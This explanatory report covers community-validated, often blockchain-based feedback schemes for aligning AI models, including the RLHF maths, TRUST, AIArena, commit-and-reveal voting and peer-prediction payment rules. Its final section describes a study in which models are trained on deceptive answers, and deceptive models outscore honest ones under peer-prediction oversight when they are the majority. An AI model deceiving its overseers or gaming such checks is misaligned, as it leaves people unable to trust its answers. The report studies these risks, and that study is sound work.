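# Decentralised, community-validated feedback for keeping AI aligned with changing human values

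## What is proposed, and the ideas it rests on

Decentralised, community-validated feedback is a proposed way of training AI models. Many people judge what a model produces, other participants check those judgements before they count, and developers repeatedly retrain the model on the result so that its behaviour keeps up with what people consider right or important. Many of the proposals come from people who work on blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, but most of the idea would work without a blockchain.

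### Whose judgements, and from when

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from enormous quantities of text. What they refuse to do, how blunt they are and how they answer a moral question come largely from a later and far smaller stage, in which people chosen by the developer compare the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues describe these people in *Crowd-SFT* (2025) as small, vetted groups. Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal write in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that it is standard practice to hire them in cheaper labour markets such as Kenya and the Philippines. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan argued in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) that the resulting model tends to reflect the particular individuals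 who guided it.

The judgements also reflect people's views at the time they were collected. If a company gathers its comparisons one spring, the model keeps applying that spring's preferences until somebody collects new ones, even if people have since changed their minds about, say, how frankly a chatbot should talk to a teenager about drugs. The proposals tend to assume that such views change rather than measure how fast they do. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work joining the two fields, list frequent shifts in public opinion among the difficulties that earlier experiments with public input ran into. Such shifts are a reason to keep asking people, but also a reason to doubt any one answer they give.

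### The loop

The proposed remedy is a five-step loop. It combines parts of several proposals, which differ in detail and often cover only some of the steps.

1. Collect feedback. A rater, paid or unpaid, reads what the model has produced and picks the better of two answers, gives a score or reports a fault. Anyone may take part, or any member of a given community.
2. Validate it. Before the rating counts, validators look it over and throw out spam, carelessness and bad faith.
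3. Weight it. Some people's ratings count for more, because of their record (a reputation weight) or because they have put down money that they stand to lose.
4. Combine it. A rule turns many conflicting ratings into one signal for training. It may take the average, or it may favour answers that win approval from people who usually disagree, which is known as bridging.
5. Retrain the model, release the new version, and begin again with its answers as the material for rating.

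Alsagheer and colleagues provide some evidence for the weighting step. They had people judge a model's answers twice, and those who had done well on a reasoning test repeated 92% of their verdicts, against 45% for the others. The trial had only ten participants. Its questions also had agreed correct answers, so it supports weighting people's judgments unequally on matters of fact much better than on matters of value.

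Because the last step feeds into the first, a mistake in one round can carry over into the next. Over many updates, the model's behaviour may move away from what people would endorse. This is called model drift, and it may happen even when every round of ratings appears sound.

The loop acts only on the late stages of training. Allen and colleagues think it infeasible to collect meaningful opinions on the mass of text a large model first learns from, and they would leave the internal design of the network to engineers. They see more room for the public in fine-tuning, and some in deciding which tests a model must pass before release, though those tests need technical skill as well as a view about values.

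### From a choice to a training signal

The usual way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect the feedback, train a reward model to predict it, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

For the first stage, the model writes two answers to the same request, A and B, and a rater picks one. Thousands of such choices give a long list of wins and losses, but a win does not measure how good an answer is. The reward model supplies the measure. It is a second network that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a number, *r*. The developer adjusts this network until its numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible, on the assumption that

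$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the predictions.

If 66% of raters prefer A, solving the equation gives a gap of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. (The match with 66% is a coincidence; if 90% preferred A, the gap would be 2.2.) If opinion then reverses, so that only 34% prefer A, the gap should be −0.66, but a reward model fitted to the old choices still gives +0.66. If the developer pools equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the gap is zero, which does not match public opinion at either date. Repeating the loop therefore does not by itself keep a model current, and somebody has to decide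 how long old judgements should count.

The single number also does not show what kind of disagreement produced it. The gap is the same whether two thirds of the public firmly want A and one third firmly want B, or everybody wavers and picks A two times in three.

In the third stage the developer trains the language model itself to maximise

$$\text{average score} \; - \; \beta \times \text{distance from the old model}$$

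where the distance is a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty is there because a reward model is a fallible stand-in for people. It has seen ratings of a limited range of answers, and without a brake the training will find odd ones that score highly and that no rater would like.

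The size of β also affects how closely the new model's choices match the raters' preferences. The best solution to this trade-off multiplies the old model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they total one. If the old model gave A and B equally often and 66% of raters prefer A, then at β = 1 the new model chooses A over B 66% of the time, as the raters do. At β = 0.1 it chooses A 99.9% of the time. Lowering β, a technical setting that the raters did not vote on, therefore turns a two-to-one majority among them into near unanimity in the model.

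A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs.

### What a blockchain adds

Those formulas don't depend on who the raters are or who keeps the files. The blockchain proposals concern how the files are kept and how money is handled. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can alter unnoticed. Allen and colleagues compare it to a public bulletin board that people can only add to. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs by fixed rules, for instance to hold deposits and pay rewards. A token is a tradable unit recorded on the blockchain, which people use for payments, deposits or votes. A stake is a deposit of tokens that a participant can lose if others judge their feedback bad. Participants have to pay the deposit in advance because a smart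 contract cannot force anyone to pay a fine afterwards, as Harris and Waggoner (2019) explain in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*.

These tools limit what can be built on them. Every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats every calculation on it, which makes calculation there expensive, so a large language model has to train and run elsewhere, with only payments, votes and records on the chain. The record is also public by default, so raters can see and copy other people's verdicts. The technology protects records from being changed, but it doesn't check their contents. For example, it can't show whether a rater read the answer before rating it. Validators and payment rules exist to deal with this problem.

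### Three things "decentralised" can mean

Allen and colleagues informally describe decentralisation as a state in which no single entity or small cluster has meaningful control of a system, and add that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. A feedback scheme can be decentralised in three ways. It can have many raters, so that no narrow group supplies the judgements. It can have many validators, so that no one office decides which judgements count. Or the model can have no single owner, so that no company can decide alone when to retrain it, what to release and who may use it.

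A system can have one of these without the others. Community Notes, the feature on the social network X through which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts, has many raters, but the AI model that learns from their ratings belongs to one company. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that spreads the checking of a model's reasoning over many auditors who put down stakes, while the model can remain a company's secret. The blockchain company Sentient says it wants a community to own its language model Dobby, but the data behind the model came from a small campaign.

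The three arrangements also address different complaints. If raters are too few and too alike, the solution is a larger and more varied group of raters, which doesn't require tokens. But adding raters won't stop a company from collecting the public's views and then ignoring them. Only a change in who controls the model can fix that.

### From 2019 to 2026

Harris and Waggoner, then at Microsoft Research, made an early version of the proposal in 2019. They described a smart contract that holds a small model, accepts data from anyone who pays a deposit, and updates the model with each contribution. This feedback loop works at that small scale, but the only input to the model in their experiment was which of 100 common words appeared in a film review. The good data they had in mind were also objectively correct, like the label "1" on a picture of that digit, whereas value judgements can't be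 checked that way.

Clifton and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in 2022. They argued that open participation would let models learn from more diverse and representative feedback, but warned of hazards, including coordinated groups or bots buying control of the vote. They also cited an informal survey of 422 participants in blockchain-run organisations, 79% of whom were men between 20 and 40. The survey is weak evidence, but it counts against assuming that an open scheme will attract a representative group of people.

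Several versions aimed at language models followed in 2025. Alsagheer and colleagues suggested that decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run themselves by votes and smart contracts, should recruit, rank and pay raters. Sotiropoulos and colleagues proposed repeatedly updating the model with feedback from an open crowd rewarded in points. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", which replaces a small group of hired raters with the whole Community Notes public, without using a blockchain. *Training AI to be Loyal*, by Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) at Sentient, gives the fullest description of the loop, in which smart contracts gather a community's values, weight them by stake and feed them to a model that changes as the community does. Most of this design was still a plan.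 Sentient made Dobby without smart contracts, by fine-tuning Llama models that Meta had already trained, so the community's choices still build on Meta's. By 2026, proposals such as TRUST offered feedback and auditing as a general service, with the labelling of training data as one of four applications.

Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that community governance of alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". The barriers they name include the difficulty of combining the values of very different groups and the poor fit between decentralised governance and centralised AI companies, which seem to have no strong incentive to share control of their models. Enforcement is also unsolved. A vote on a blockchain can change a program on that blockchain, but it cannot make a company retrain a model on the company's own machines. For the largest models, nobody can yet prove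 that the training followed the vote. The Decentralization Research Center, which favours alternatives to concentrated AI, surveyed them in October 2026 and found working systems in every area except chip manufacturing and training at the largest scale, which remain in few hands.

Community Notes is the nearest thing to an exception. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has trained a version called CN Grok on what volunteers found helpful in the past. CN Grok drafts notes, volunteers rate them alongside notes by human writers, and a bridging rule decides which ones the public sees. The automated writer built around CN Grok and a standard Grok model wrote 52% of the notes that passed the bridging rule in June 2026. Some feedback reaches this writer without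 retraining, because one of its filters compares each new draft with the latest 100 notes that passed and the latest 100 that failed because of volunteers' ratings. Miller and colleagues also mention that the company paused updates to its models for those four weeks of measurement, which suggests that it otherwise updates them from time to time.

So a large AI developer does use the cycle of rating, combining and retraining, but only for one narrow job. The volunteers judge whether a note is helpful, which is a much narrower question than how a general assistant should behave. They make the final decision on which notes appear on X, while SpaceXAI decides how and when to train the model that writes them.

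## Collecting and checking feedback on a blockchain

Community Notes depends on one company to collect the ratings, apply the rules and train the model. Blockchain designs use smart contracts for the first two jobs and sometimes the third. This section follows one piece of feedback through two such designs. Harris and Waggoner built the first in 2019, and it is now mainly of historical interest. The second is the labelling scheme in TRUST, which Huang and colleagues published in April 2026.

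### A film review in 2019

To teach the 2019 model that a film review is negative, for example, a participant sends the smart contract a list of the common words that appear in the review, the label "negative" and a deposit. The contract checks the deposit, stores the example on the blockchain and updates the model.

The model is a perceptron, one of the simplest learning programs. It has a weight for each word and classifies a review as positive or negative based on the total weight of its words. If the classification matches the participant's label, the model stays the same. Otherwise, the contract shifts the weights of the review's words towards that label. In May 2019, putting this model on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, cost $4.06 in transaction fees. Adding a 15-word example cost 19 cents, or 26 cents if the model had to change. Using the model was free because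 reading a blockchain costs nothing.

The harder part is deciding whether "negative" was right. Harris and Waggoner's self-assessment rule leaves that decision to the model itself:

1. The developer starts with a model that has already had enough training to be mostly right.
2. A participant submits an example with a deposit. The deposit is larger if somebody has just updated the model, so pushing the model around with a burst of submissions is expensive.
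3. Everyone waits, for at least a week in Harris and Waggoner's suggestion. People who think the label is wrong can submit the same example with a different label.
4. If the model now agrees with the participant's label, the participant can take back the whole deposit, and the contract counts the example as good.
5. If the model disagrees, other participants can claim parts of the deposit. Each person's part depends on how many of the good examples so far came from them.

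A participant who supplied 30 of 200 good examples could take 15% of a lost deposit. Participants can't at first use a second account to recover their own lost deposits, because a new account hasn't supplied any good examples.

The rule is circular, since "good" means only that the model's prediction matches the label after the wait. Harris and Waggoner point out that participants can play safe by submitting what the model already predicts, which would bias the model towards those predictions. They also warn that ambiguous examples can cost honest people money. "The movie is okay" is neither clearly happy nor sad, but the contract accepts only one of the two labels.

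This problem gets worse when values change, because the rule penalises people who submit a new view early. They are betting against a model that learned from the old view, and they get their money back only if enough others submit the new one before the wait ends.

### The 2020 simulations

Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, tested the self-assessment rule by simulating two participants, one representing good users and the other bad users. Each began with 10,000 units of currency. The good participant labelled nearly every example correctly and submitted one about every ten minutes. The bad participant reversed every label and submitted about once an hour, but was willing to pay deposits twice as large. Participants had to wait one day for a refund.

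Harris ran three kinds of model on three tasks. The models were the perceptron, a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs with each label, and a nearest centroid classifier, which averages the examples under each label and picks the label whose average is closest. Each model started with a tenth of the training data and received the rest one example at a time.

| Task | Accuracy under attack | Fee to set up a perceptron | Fee per update |
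|---|---|---|---|
| Spot unreliable news articles | Held up; the perceptron was the most accurate | $46.20 | $0.39 |
| Tell cycling from running by heart rate, speed and gender | Naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed near their best possible levels of 97.0% and 95.1%; the perceptron dropped sharply several times, then recovered | $13.39 | $0.34 |
| Tell positive from negative film reviews | Held up; naive Bayes did best | $46.07 | $0.50 |

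In all nine combinations, the good participant made a profit and the bad one lost money. On the film reviews, the bad participant lost most or all of the original 10,000. The fees are at September 2020 prices.

The set-up favoured the good participant, who submitted about six times as often. This participant also checked the model's accuracy on a separate test set before submitting, and was less likely to submit when it was low. That strategy requires known right answers, which nobody has for a question like "Was this reply too blunt?" Both sides started with the same amount of money, and Harris left the case of a much richer attacker to future work.

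Later designs keep the deposit but change the condition for getting it back. In *DeRelayL* (2026), people who train a model recover their deposits if the model performs well on test data, which again requires known correct answers.

### A comparison of two answers in 2026

In TRUST, people, rather than the model being trained, judge the feedback. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two replies to a teenager's question about drugs is better. The developer deposits tokens and specifies the pay and the kind of rater wanted. Three to five people claim the item, and each picks a reply without seeing the others' choices. Language models then look for inconsistencies, and the system measures how much the raters agree and flags items with low agreement for review. Some items have known answers, to catch raters who click at random.

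Each judgement gets a quality score:

$$Q = w_1 A + w_2 H + w_3 C + w_4 E$$

*A* is the rater's agreement with the others, *H* is performance on the trap items, *C* is consistency with the rater's own past pattern, and *E* reflects credentials. Each weight *w* sets how much its term counts. Raters earn in proportion to their scores, and those who do badly lose stake and reputation.

Huang and colleagues don't give values for the four weights, although these largely determine whose judgements are kept. A high weight on agreement lowers the scores of an honest minority on a contested question. If consistency has a high weight, people who have changed their minds score lower, even though a system for following values needs to detect such changes. Trap items help only with questions that have a known answer.

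In an example for auditing, another part of TRUST, a vote that matches the consensus counts as correct and earns 6 tokens. A vote against the consensus costs 8 tokens at most half the time. At that maximum rate, a voter who matches the consensus a fraction *a* of the time earns 6*a* − 4(1 − *a*) tokens per vote on average, which is zero at *a* = 0.4. People who side with the majority less often than that lose tokens on average, even if they vote sincerely. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) instead uses peer prediction to pay participants, a family of formulas that compare reports without treating the majority as right.

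### Why commit-and-reveal prevents copying

Paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to wait and copy the votes already on the public record. TRUST prevents this with commit-and-reveal, which relies on a hash function, a function that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, changing the text gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code.

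The rater chooses a vote *v* and a long random string *r*, known as a salt, and sends the contract only the code

$$c = \text{Hash}(v \,\|\, r)$$

where ‖ means that the salt follows the vote. After the deadline for commitments, everyone sends in their vote and salt. The contract computes the hash again and accepts the vote if the result matches *c*.

Before the deadline, a would-be copier sees only codes. The salt is needed because there are only two possible votes. Without it, the copier could hash both and see which one matched. Votes become visible after the deadline, when it is too late to change them. A rater who dislikes how the vote is going might refuse to reveal their own, so TRUST takes the round's stake from anyone who refuses.

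The formula Huang and colleagues published still lets one rater copy another's vote. The copier can submit the other rater's code unchanged, wait for that rater to reveal the vote and salt, and then submit the same pair. The contract can prevent this by rejecting duplicate codes or by requiring each rater to include their own account number in the hash. No version of the method stops raters from agreeing on an answer privately, or one person from voting through several accounts.

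Harris and Waggoner had used the same device in 2019 for a different payment rule, in which a sponsor rewards people for improving the model on test data. The sponsor splits the test data into 100 parts and uploads their hashes, and the contract picks ten parts at random for immediate release. Participants can then see roughly what the test contains, and the sponsor can't change the test data after seeing their contributions. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) implements commit-and-reveal on a test version of Ethereum for language models that grade one another, with no human graders.

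### Which parts of TRUST have evidence

Huang and colleagues report no experiment on the labelling scheme. Their main tests concern auditing, in which computer programs, language models and people check the steps of a model's reasoning. TRUST was 72.4% accurate in these tests, more accurate than the methods they compared it with. Studies with 30 human participants gave an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. For an earlier version in 2025, Huang and colleagues used 200 problems whose steps had known correct answers.

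These results support using TRUST to find mistakes in reasoning, but offer little evidence about using it to collect opinions on how a model should behave. Huang and colleagues write that their way of dividing up a model's reasoning suits mathematics, science and code, and that extending it to ethical reasoning and open-ended dialogue would need further work.

A mistake in their arithmetic also matters for small groups of raters. They assume that one human voter in ten is malicious and always votes wrongly, and that the rest are right 70% of the time. A voter picked at random is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A sound item passes if at least four voters out of five approve it. Huang and colleagues put the chance of that at 84.7%, but their formula gives

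$$5 \times 0.63^4 \times 0.37 + 0.63^5 \approx 0.39$$

Under their own assumptions, a group of five would pass fewer than half of sound items. Requiring only three of the five votes would raise that share to 73%. Adding voters reliably helps only under a simple majority rule like this. TRUST requires about two thirds of the votes, and because a randomly chosen voter is right only 63% of the time, a very large group would reject nearly every sound item. More accurate voters would help under either rule, but they cost more.

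### Trainers and validators in AIArena

AIArena has had far more participants than either of these schemes, though its validators check trained models, not people's ratings. In *AIArena* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), someone defines a task and supplies evaluation data. Trainers put down stakes, train models on their own machines and submit them. Validators, who also put down stakes, run each model on the evaluation data and report a score. The system averages the scores, giving more weight to validators with larger stakes, and pays validators more the closer their scores are to that average. People who own tokens but lack the skill or equipment to take part directly can lend their stake to a trainer or validator for a share of the reward.

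Validators use different evaluation data for the final check than for the daily ones, so trainers can't simply tune their models to the test. In the last phase of the work, any validator can accuse a trainer of submitting a stolen model. A trainer who can't prove that the training took place forfeits the reward to the accuser.

Between April and December 2024, the platform ran on a test network, where tokens have no real value. It attracted 603 trainers, 1,051 validators and 63,265 lenders of stake. They worked on 16 tasks, including a chatbot that plays a character and a program that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Trainers produced 18,656 models, and validators sent in more than 2.2 million scores.

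The winning models beat general-purpose ones, including some larger ones, on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues examined. In the database task, the best entry had an error measure of 0.080, against 0.322 for the best general model. Beating a general model is a fairly low bar for a model trained specially for the task. Wang and colleagues also report a "human preferences" comparison, but a language model, GPT-4o, judged it.

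AIArena shows that token rewards and smart contracts can coordinate a large number of strangers, but its validators had a much easier job than raters of values. Two honest validators who run the same model on the same data should get nearly the same score, so a large gap suggests error or fraud. When people compare replies about drugs, they may disagree even if they are all honest.

### What fits on a blockchain

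AIArena keeps training off the blockchain and rewards on it, and most later designs make a similar split because of cost. Harris and Waggoner estimated in 2019 that uploading MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, to a blockchain would cost about $65,000. Ethereum also limits a contract's size to 24 kilobytes, as *SettleFL* (2026) notes. A language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

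Ethereum also limits speed. It processes transactions in batches called blocks, and each block has a ceiling on gas, the unit of computing work that users pay for. The ceiling was around 8 million in May 2019. By November 2026 it was 60 million, and developers were considering raising it to as much as 200 million, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories*. One update to Harris's news model took 263,517 gas, so a block at the 60 million ceiling could hold 227 updates if nobody else were using Ethereum. That model had about a thousand weights, whereas training a large language model means adjusting billions of weights many thousands of times.

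Deposits, payments, votes and hashes are small enough to store on a blockchain. A hash usually takes 32 bytes, whether it represents one rating or an entire model, and anyone with the original file can check it against the hash. TRUST keeps the material that people judge in encrypted form on the InterPlanetary File System, a network of computers that finds each file by its hash. The blockchain stores these file hashes, along with the hashed votes, the verdicts and a list of who checked what. The file hashes reveal any change to a file, but they cannot restore it if every copy is lost.

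Huang and colleagues plan to save more money by collecting votes on cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum and keeping only stakes, final verdicts and payments on Ethereum itself. *SettleFL* warns that such alternatives often require users to trust additional parties.

For most feedback, the human work would take more time and money than the blockchain. Huang and colleagues estimate that an automated check takes 7.5 seconds, including 0.6 seconds to count the votes and settle the result. They give two estimates of how long a check by human experts takes, one to five minutes and up to a day, and two of what it costs, $1 to $10 and $0.50 to $2. At the higher prices, a comparison with five raters would cost $5 to $50 before blockchain fees.

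### What the record proves

When such a system works as designed, an outsider can check, without trusting the operator, that a particular account committed to an answer before the deadline and later revealed that same answer. The outsider can also check that the contract counted the answer and paid by the published rule, and that the developer's current file of ratings matches the hash recorded on the blockchain. These checks help protect against a company quietly editing ratings it doesn't like.

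But an unaltered judgement may still be insincere or unwise. In the ten-person trial by Alsagheer and colleagues, raters who had done well on the reasoning test disagreed with an expert's answer key on 8% of items, while the others disagreed on 34%. A blockchain would have preserved both sets of judgements equally well. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend blockchain records for checking on raters but didn't test any.

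The record also doesn't cover what happens before replies are rated or after the ratings are recorded. A developer can withhold embarrassing replies from raters, or publish the hash of a set of ratings and then train the model on something else.

Making the record more complete would also make it more intrusive. Harris and Waggoner advised using their system only for data that is safe to publish, such as a question about tomorrow's weather. A model's values often matter most in conversations about health, sex, religion or politics, and rating such a conversation can reveal the rater's own views. TRUST encrypts the material under review and gives each checker only a fragment, which mainly protects the company whose model is being checked. Voters get less protection, because the contract design that Huang and colleagues publish shows each revealed vote next to the account number of the person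 who cast it.

An account number links all of a person's votes without revealing who that person is. If anyone connects the number to the person even once, for instance through a payment, they can read the whole voting history, including opinions the person gave up years ago. Public votes also let a briber confirm that a rater voted as agreed, which is one reason elections use secret ballots.

Developers could keep the checkers' votes off the blockchain and publish only a salted hash of them. If they later deleted the votes and the salt, the hash would reveal practically nothing. But outsiders would then have no way to check the count, and making that possible was the main reason for using a blockchain. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was correct without showing its inputs, might eventually let outsiders check the count while the votes stay private. Huang and colleagues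 list these proofs as future work, but only for hiding the model's reasoning from the checkers.

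## Paying for honest judgements without an answer key

Unlike AIArena's validators, people who judge how frankly a chatbot should talk to a teenager about drugs have no correct score to match. The operator can compare their verdicts only with other raters' reports, so any payment for quality has to depend on those reports.

### What paying for agreement does

The simplest rule pays a rater one token for giving the same answer as another rater picked at random. Suppose 80% of raters think the chatbot should refuse the teenager's question, and 20% have come to think it should answer frankly. If everyone else reports honestly, a rater earns 0.8 tokens on average for reporting "refuse" and 0.2 for reporting "answer". The rule therefore penalises the people whose values change first, because they earn 0.6 tokens less per question by reporting their new view than by reporting the majority's.

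The penalty for reporting B can also persist after most raters have come to favour it, because pay depends on what other raters report, not on what they privately think. If the people who have moved to B protect their income by reporting A, the record shows unanimous support for A, and the next person to change their mind would earn nothing by reporting B. Even when 60% privately favour B, a rater who expects the others to keep reporting A earns more by doing the same. A developer who retrains on these ratings would see no change in opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that how developers obtain feedback determines which preferences they observe.

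Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem in online marketplaces. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if the site pays for agreement, the buyer will not report the bad experience.

### Peer prediction

Their solution, peer prediction, uses each report as evidence about what somebody else will report. The operator starts with figures on how ratings usually fall. When a rater reports, the operator calculates how likely each possible report from a second rater now is. The first rater's pay then depends on how much probability this forecast gave to what the second rater actually reported:

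$$\text{payment} = \alpha \ln g(s \mid a) + k$$

Here *a* is the first rater's report, *s* is the second rater's, and *g* is the forecast probability of *s* given *a*. The logarithm is one of several proper scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters their best average score when they state their true probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the operator adds a constant *k* to make the payments attractive. A larger α makes careful work more worthwhile.

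In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's example, half of all products are good and half are poor. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. A buyer who disliked a product should think that the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking it. For a buyer who liked it, the figure is 71%. Both figures are above one half, so under an agreement payment everyone should report "good". Under peer prediction with α = 1 and *k* = 0, the disappointed buyer can expect

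$$\begin{aligned}
\text{honest report of "bad":}\quad & 0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69\\
\text{false report of "good":}\quad & 0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75
\end{aligned}$$

and does better by being honest. In effect, the formula moves a threshold. An agreement payment makes "good" the better report for anyone who expects more than 50% of others to say it. With these numbers, peer prediction raises the threshold to about 63%, which lies between the expectations of the two kinds of buyer and so separates them.

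The threshold depends on the operator's figures, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest estimating from past ratings. This is a weakness when values change. Suppose opinion has turned against a kind of product, and a buyer who liked one now expects only 55% of others to agree. The operator still uses the old figures, so this buyer earns more by reporting "bad". Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser recognise that raters who know something the operator doesn't may distort their reports, and propose letting raters state such beliefs as well, preferably before they see the product.

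They also assume that raters share the same expectations and differ only by chance in how they experience the same quality. If raters differ systematically, as fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies do, and as people usually do on questions of value, the operator has to model each type of rater separately.

Even when every assumption holds, honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it pays best for each rater if the others are honest too. Other equilibria exist. If all buyers in the example say "good" whatever they experienced, each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, while honest buyers average about −0.63. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites a proof that, under these scoring rules, always giving the same answer can be an equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

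### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, published a method in 2004 that doesn't require the operator to know how ratings usually fall. In his Bayesian truth serum, each rater gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of raters will give each answer. An answer earns an information score for being more common than the raters predicted:

$$\text{information score of answer } k = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

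where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer *k* and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted.

Suppose everyone in the chatbot example predicts that 10% will report B, and 20% do. B then scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A scores about −0.12, because 80% report it when 90% were predicted to, so the people who have changed their minds now earn more than the majority.

The full score also rewards accurate predictions. It adds

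$$\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

where $y_k$ is the rater's own prediction for answer *k*. This term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Here it costs every rater about 0.04, which leaves totals of 0.65 for B and −0.16 for A. When the two parts have equal weight, the scores of all raters add up to zero, so an operator who wants everyone to earn something has to pay a flat fee as well.

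Raters earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who has moved to B takes this as a hint that others have too, and so expects B to be more common than the average rater will predict, just as a rater who holds A does for A. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a 1977 experiment that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing.

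The truth serum rewards views that are more common than raters predicted, and new views do not always meet that condition. If heavy news coverage leads raters to predict that 30% will report B, but only 20% do, B scores −0.41 and A scores 0.13. Once predictions match the actual split, both score zero. The method therefore removes the automatic penalty for being in a minority, but people who change their minds early can still lose money on some questions.

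Its guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium also requires raters to start from a shared prior (the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided), update those beliefs by the rules of probability and belong to a large population. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people fit this description, since predictions vary considerably even among people who give the same answer. Small groups are also a problem because with five raters, as in some TRUST tasks, one person's answer moves the actual share by 20 percentage points.

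Both methods guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough if raters value each extra point equally. But if an operator pays a bonus only above some score, a rater may prefer to gamble on a dishonest answer. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing method makes honesty best for every payment that rises with the score without strong assumptions. They designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

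### The truth serum in surveys

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. One third of the items were made up, so the researchers could count false claims, but the scoring formula did not use this information.

The first experiment had 133 participants. The top-scoring third of the truth-serum groups received $25 each, as did a random third of the other groups. Some participants in each condition also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. In the second experiment, 117 students saw their earnings after every item, and the bonus for claiming recognition was 25 cents.

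| How participants earned money | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment unrelated to answers | 20% | 24% |
| The same, plus a bonus for each item claimed | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus a bonus for each item claimed | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum cancelled nearly all of the effect of paying people to exaggerate. In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec did not explain the payments or ask for honesty. The 27 participants claimed 19% of the invented items overall and claimed fewer as they went along, so they seem to have learned from the payments alone.

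Some false claims persisted because people honestly believed them. In the second experiment, 54% of those paid only by the truth serum said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term close to "interjection". The truth serum can also favour false answers if enough people are already giving them. In the first experiment, among people paid a bonus for claiming items but not paid by the truth serum, claiming an invented item would have earned a higher truth-serum score than denying it.

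These are the method's most encouraging results with human participants, but recognising a name is a fairly simple question of fact. Weaver and Prelec also applied the truth serum to judgements about contributing to a public good, which are closer to questions of value. They report that it removed a bias common in such surveys. There seems to be no published test of either peer prediction or the truth serum on people who rate the output of AI models.

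### Language models in place of raters

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to language models, with models taking the place of the human participants. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model earns the difference:

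$$\log P(\text{first answer} \mid \text{second answer}) - \log P(\text{first answer})$$

An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert predict other answers.

By their first theorem, if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. The second theorem matters more for values because it allows priors to differ. If the priors of participants and experts come from the same population and differ only within some limit, then in a large enough group honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying. Neither theorem covers participants who coordinate their lies.

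In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, but this method worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

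The method was much weaker outside technical subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because priors differ less in scientific subjects. If they are right, questions of value would be among the hardest cases. In one test with four participants, deceptive models also scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group, although honest models usually still scored higher when the expert was much smaller.

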